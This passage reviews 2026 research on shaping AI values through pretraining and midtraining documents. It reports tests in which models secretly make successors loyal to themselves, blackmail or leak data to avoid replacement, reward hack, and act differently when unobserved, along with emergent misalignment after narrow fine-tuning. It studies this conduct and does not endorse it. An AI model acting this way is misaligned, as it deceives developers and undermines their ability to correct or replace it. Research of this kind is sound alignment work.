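All of this concerns how a model responds to harmful requests. An AI agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, such as deceiving its developers, and a stock refusal does not prevent that. Several groups have tried to influence this kind of behaviour before post-training.

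### Pretraining on documents about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. For one model, they filtered out most text about AI. For two others, they kept the ordinary data and added about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, lectures and film plots, in which an AI system faces a tempting bad option. The AI takes the bad option in one model's synthetic documents and declines it in the other's.

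They tested the models on 4,174 questions with two possible actions. In one, an AI that is designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The post-training was the same for every model, with about 2.15 million conversations followed by preference tuning. These are the shares of questions on which the models chose the bad action:

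| Text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
| Ordinary, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, even on the textbook questions. On the matched questions, the base model trained on them was 36 points ahead of the one trained on ordinary data. About three fifths of that lead, 22 points, remained after post-training.

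The documents about misbehaving AI made the base model slightly worse than the one trained on ordinary data, but post-training reversed that order. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

The timing of the documents also mattered. Tice and colleagues tried adding the well-behaved AI only during mid-training, or only in a short extra stage of 1 billion tokens afterwards:

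| When the documents were added | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9% | 13% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6% | 24% |
| Extra stage after mid-training | 0.5 billion | 1% | 15% |

Adding the documents late had the largest effect on the base model, but less of it survived post-training. A base model's score is therefore a poor guide to how well its values will survive post-training. But each row is a single training run, so the first two late-stage figures after post-training could differ partly by chance.

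Ordinary training can produce similarly low scores without a special set of stories. The finished Olmo 3 7B, which Tice and colleagues tested for comparison, chose the bad action on 15% of the matched questions, close to the 13% of their best model. Olmo had much more training of every kind, including reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show which part was responsible.

The test is fairly undemanding, since the model only has to pick one of two described actions. The safety examples in post-training also mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, and had little to do with deception or power-seeking. Post-training aimed at those problems might have left a smaller difference between the models. The base models also differed on personality tests, in traits such as psychopathy, but the same post-training removed most of that difference.

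Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 730 million more tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises to see whether they would revert towards their base-model behaviour. The scores stayed roughly where post-training had left them. An earlier version of this test seemed to show some models reverting, but that result didn't hold up. If it had, it would have been good evidence that post-training only covers up base-model behaviour.

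However, all of Tice and colleagues' models became broadly misaligned when fine-tuned on subtly bad medical, financial or sports advice. This effect, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more broadly, is called emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI recommended absolute censorship when asked about ruling the world.

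*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar failure with a more targeted approach. The researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking (earning a reward by cheating on the task) as something that helps developers find flaws. They thought a model that believed this might learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways. The documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment. The model had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't show what the same documents would do before post-training.

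### Identical fine-tuning, different values

The clearest evidence that earlier training can shape values comes from an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Li, Wichers and colleagues took two copies of the Llama 3.1-8B base model and trained each on documents about a different model spec, a description of how a model should behave. One spec explained a set of cheese preferences by a belief in affordable goods, and the other explained the same preferences by a fondness for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie.

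The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. The cheese conversations used for fine-tuning fitted both values equally well, so the difference must have come from the documents. Without those conversations, the documents had a weaker effect, which suggests that the two kinds of training work together.

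Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking data. They wrote a spec that explains why an AI shouldn't put its own survival first, trained models on documents about it, and then fine-tuned them on simple conversations. These are the average rates of harmful behaviour:

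| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The conversations were short and involved no tools, so the models had to apply what they learned to a very different setting. With the documents, they also needed 10 to 60 times fewer fine-tuning examples to reach the same rate.

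With enough examples, though, Qwen3-32B reached nearly zero through fine-tuning with written reasoning alone. The documents may therefore be an efficient way to teach these values, but not the only way. Both methods had almost solved the test by then, so a harder test might still show a difference between them. Alibaba also never released a base version of Qwen3-32B, so the model had presumably gone through Alibaba's post-training before it was trained on the documents. For that model, the experiment shows that explaining principles before demonstrating them helps, but not whether doing so before post-training helps.

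Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing a spec. Some models trained on bare rules misread their own safety policies to justify harmful actions, as Qwen2.5-32B did in 20% of cases. Adding reasons for the rules cut that rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. It would be odd for reasons to matter this much if tuning taught only a format.

A larger study in 2026 followed the effect through several stages of training. The researchers started with Nemotron-3-Super, a base model with 120 billion weights, and mid-trained four copies on ordinary text mixed with documents based on the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The documents came to about 137 or 258 million tokens, depending on the version. They mid-trained a fifth copy, the control, on the ordinary text alone. The researchers tested all five copies after mid-training, after supervised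 fine-tuning, and after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

In a test that gives the model a motive to blackmail someone, the copies trained on the constitution blackmailed less often than the control, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points at the three stages. Supervised fine-tuning made every copy more likely to blackmail but left the gap almost unchanged. The copies trained on the constitution also kept an advantage on general questions about AI safety.

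Their advantage on other tests disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. These tests measured whether a model behaves differently when nobody appears to be watching, whether it gives in when a user pushes back, and how it handles conflicts between values. One possible explanation is that the documents taught the models how to behave by default but weren't enough to teach them to resist pressure.

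Changing the order of the documents made little difference, and neither did adding written deliberation. The researchers didn't try the same content during fine-tuning, so the results can't show that mid-training was the best stage for it, as with the earlier comparison of safety mid-training and fine-tuning. They also used no preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

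OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, fills part of that gap. The researchers trained copies of a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, either about well-behaved AI or about misbehaving AI. A third copy did not receive this training. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

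On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, although the differences were smaller than in the original study. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the copies trained on the two sets of documents mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on documents about misbehaving AI even did better on one test of concern for human well-being, while the copy trained on documents about well-behaved AI did better on blackmail. On tests of agents, which included impossible coding tasks that test whether a model cheats, the three copies had about the same average score.

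The documents may never have had much effect on realistic behaviour, so the results don't establish that reinforcement learning erased the values. The differences survived on the questions closest to the documents and were missing on the tests furthest from them. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents helped in chats because they made the topic of alignment more prominent, regardless of how the AI in the stories behaved. The amount of training text, 340 million tokens, may also have been too small.

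*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* separates these possibilities better because the researchers invented the values. In their main experiment, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. It can choose the cheapest crew, or follow a charter and choose by qualifications and whose turn it is. The researchers mid-trained models on documents about dispatchers who use one method or the other, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both methods pick the same crew.

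When the methods gave different answers, a model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time. A model trained on documents about saving money chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. As with the cheeses, the earlier documents determined how the models interpreted ambiguous examples.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. After this change, the first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. Yet the first model could still recite the charter, and its answers in conversation still favored following rules over making money. Asking a model about its values is therefore a poor way to find out whether post-training has changed them.

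The documents were also only partly effective for rules that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. Two of the charter's seven clauses never came up in the fine-tuning examples. Training on the documents raised one model's rate of following these two clauses from 19% to 53%, and another's from 26% to 37%. The gain was smaller when the documents only described the clauses and gave no worked examples of them. This matters because developers would like to teach principles for situations they can't foresee and so can't give examples of.

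To test reinforcement learning, the researchers needed a model that could already reason well. They mid-trained a Gemma 4 base model and added the resulting change in its weights to Google's post-trained version:

new weights = post-trained weights + (mid-trained weights − base weights)

They then trained it on the same ambiguous task in different ways. After supervised fine-tuning, the model with the charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and all the models slightly preferred the cheapest crew.

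This happened even though the reward never favoured saving money over following the charter. A plausible reason is that comparing prices is easier than applying several rules in order without writing anything down, so attempts that compared prices earned the reward more reliably. When the model could write out its reasoning, reinforcement learning reduced the effect of the documents only slightly. The model often considered the charter's rules in its reasoning, sometimes quoting them word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

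The experiment was unusual in adding the documents' effect to a model that had already been through post-training. The researchers also ran most versions only once, and developers may have better methods. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026) found that improvements from documents about Claude's constitution can persist through reinforcement learning.

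### Selecting a character or overriding it

One interpretation of these results is that post-training selects among characters the model has already learned. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, and post-training as bringing out and refining one of them, the Assistant. This is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, except that post-training selects a character rather than a format. The alternative is that strong enough post-training determines how a model behaves, whatever it learned earlier.

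The cheese experiment supports selection, since the same fine-tuning brought out whichever value the documents had prepared. The lasting difference in blackmail also supports selection. So does emergent misalignment, because bad medical advice is a small part of what a reckless character would say, and training on it seems to bring out the rest. The convergence after reinforcement learning without written reasoning supports overriding, and so does the fact that personality traits mostly vanished in Tice and colleagues' post-training.

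The 164 examples are harder to classify. They clearly overrode the documents, but selection could produce the same result. Suppose a model is choosing between two explanations of its fine-tuning data, the charter and saving money. By the usual rule for updating on evidence,

odds after training = odds before training × (how much better each example fits one explanation than the other)

with one such factor for every example. An ambiguous example fits both equally well, so its factor is 1 and the documents decide the outcome. Suppose the documents have made the charter 1,000 times as likely as saving money, and each contradictory example fits saving money twice as well. Ten examples multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, which is enough to cancel the documents' effect. With 20, saving money is 1,000 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and a network doesn't necessarily learn this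 way, but they show how a little data could reverse a preference without teaching the model anything new.

Selection can't be the whole explanation, though. The model trained on documents about saving money had never seen the fictional charter, so it had no charter-following character to select. Fine-tuning must have taught it at least some of the rules. This may be why contradictory examples changed its behaviour less than the other model's, whose examples favoured saving money, a motive familiar from ordinary text. Post-training probably selects behaviour that is already familiar and has to teach behaviour that isn't, much as reinforcement learning can sharpen one skill and expand another.

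The same findings can support or undermine the superficial alignment hypothesis because "superficial" can describe either the amount of training or its effect. Measured by information, training on 164 examples is a very small adaptation, which supports the hypothesis. But it changed which action the model took in most of the disputed cases, and few people would call that a change of format. People who depend on the model care more about this effect than about the amount of training.

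Tice and colleagues' results are good evidence that training before post-training can affect a finished model's values, but weaker evidence that ordinary text does, because most of the improvement came from synthetic documents that the researchers wrote for the purpose. Ordinary text also seems to have some influence, but most of it didn't last in these experiments. Filtering out ordinary text about AI made the base model choose the bad action less often, by 14 points on the matched questions, but after post-training the difference was only 4 points.

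Researchers could measure how firmly models hold a value by giving models with different amounts of earlier training the same contradictory examples, a few at a time, and counting how many it takes to reverse their behaviour. If values from pretraining are deeply rooted, the count should rise steeply with the amount of earlier training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* comes closest to this experiment. It found that, in models trained on up to a billion tokens of documents, small changes in the fine-tuning examples mattered more than large changes in the number of documents.
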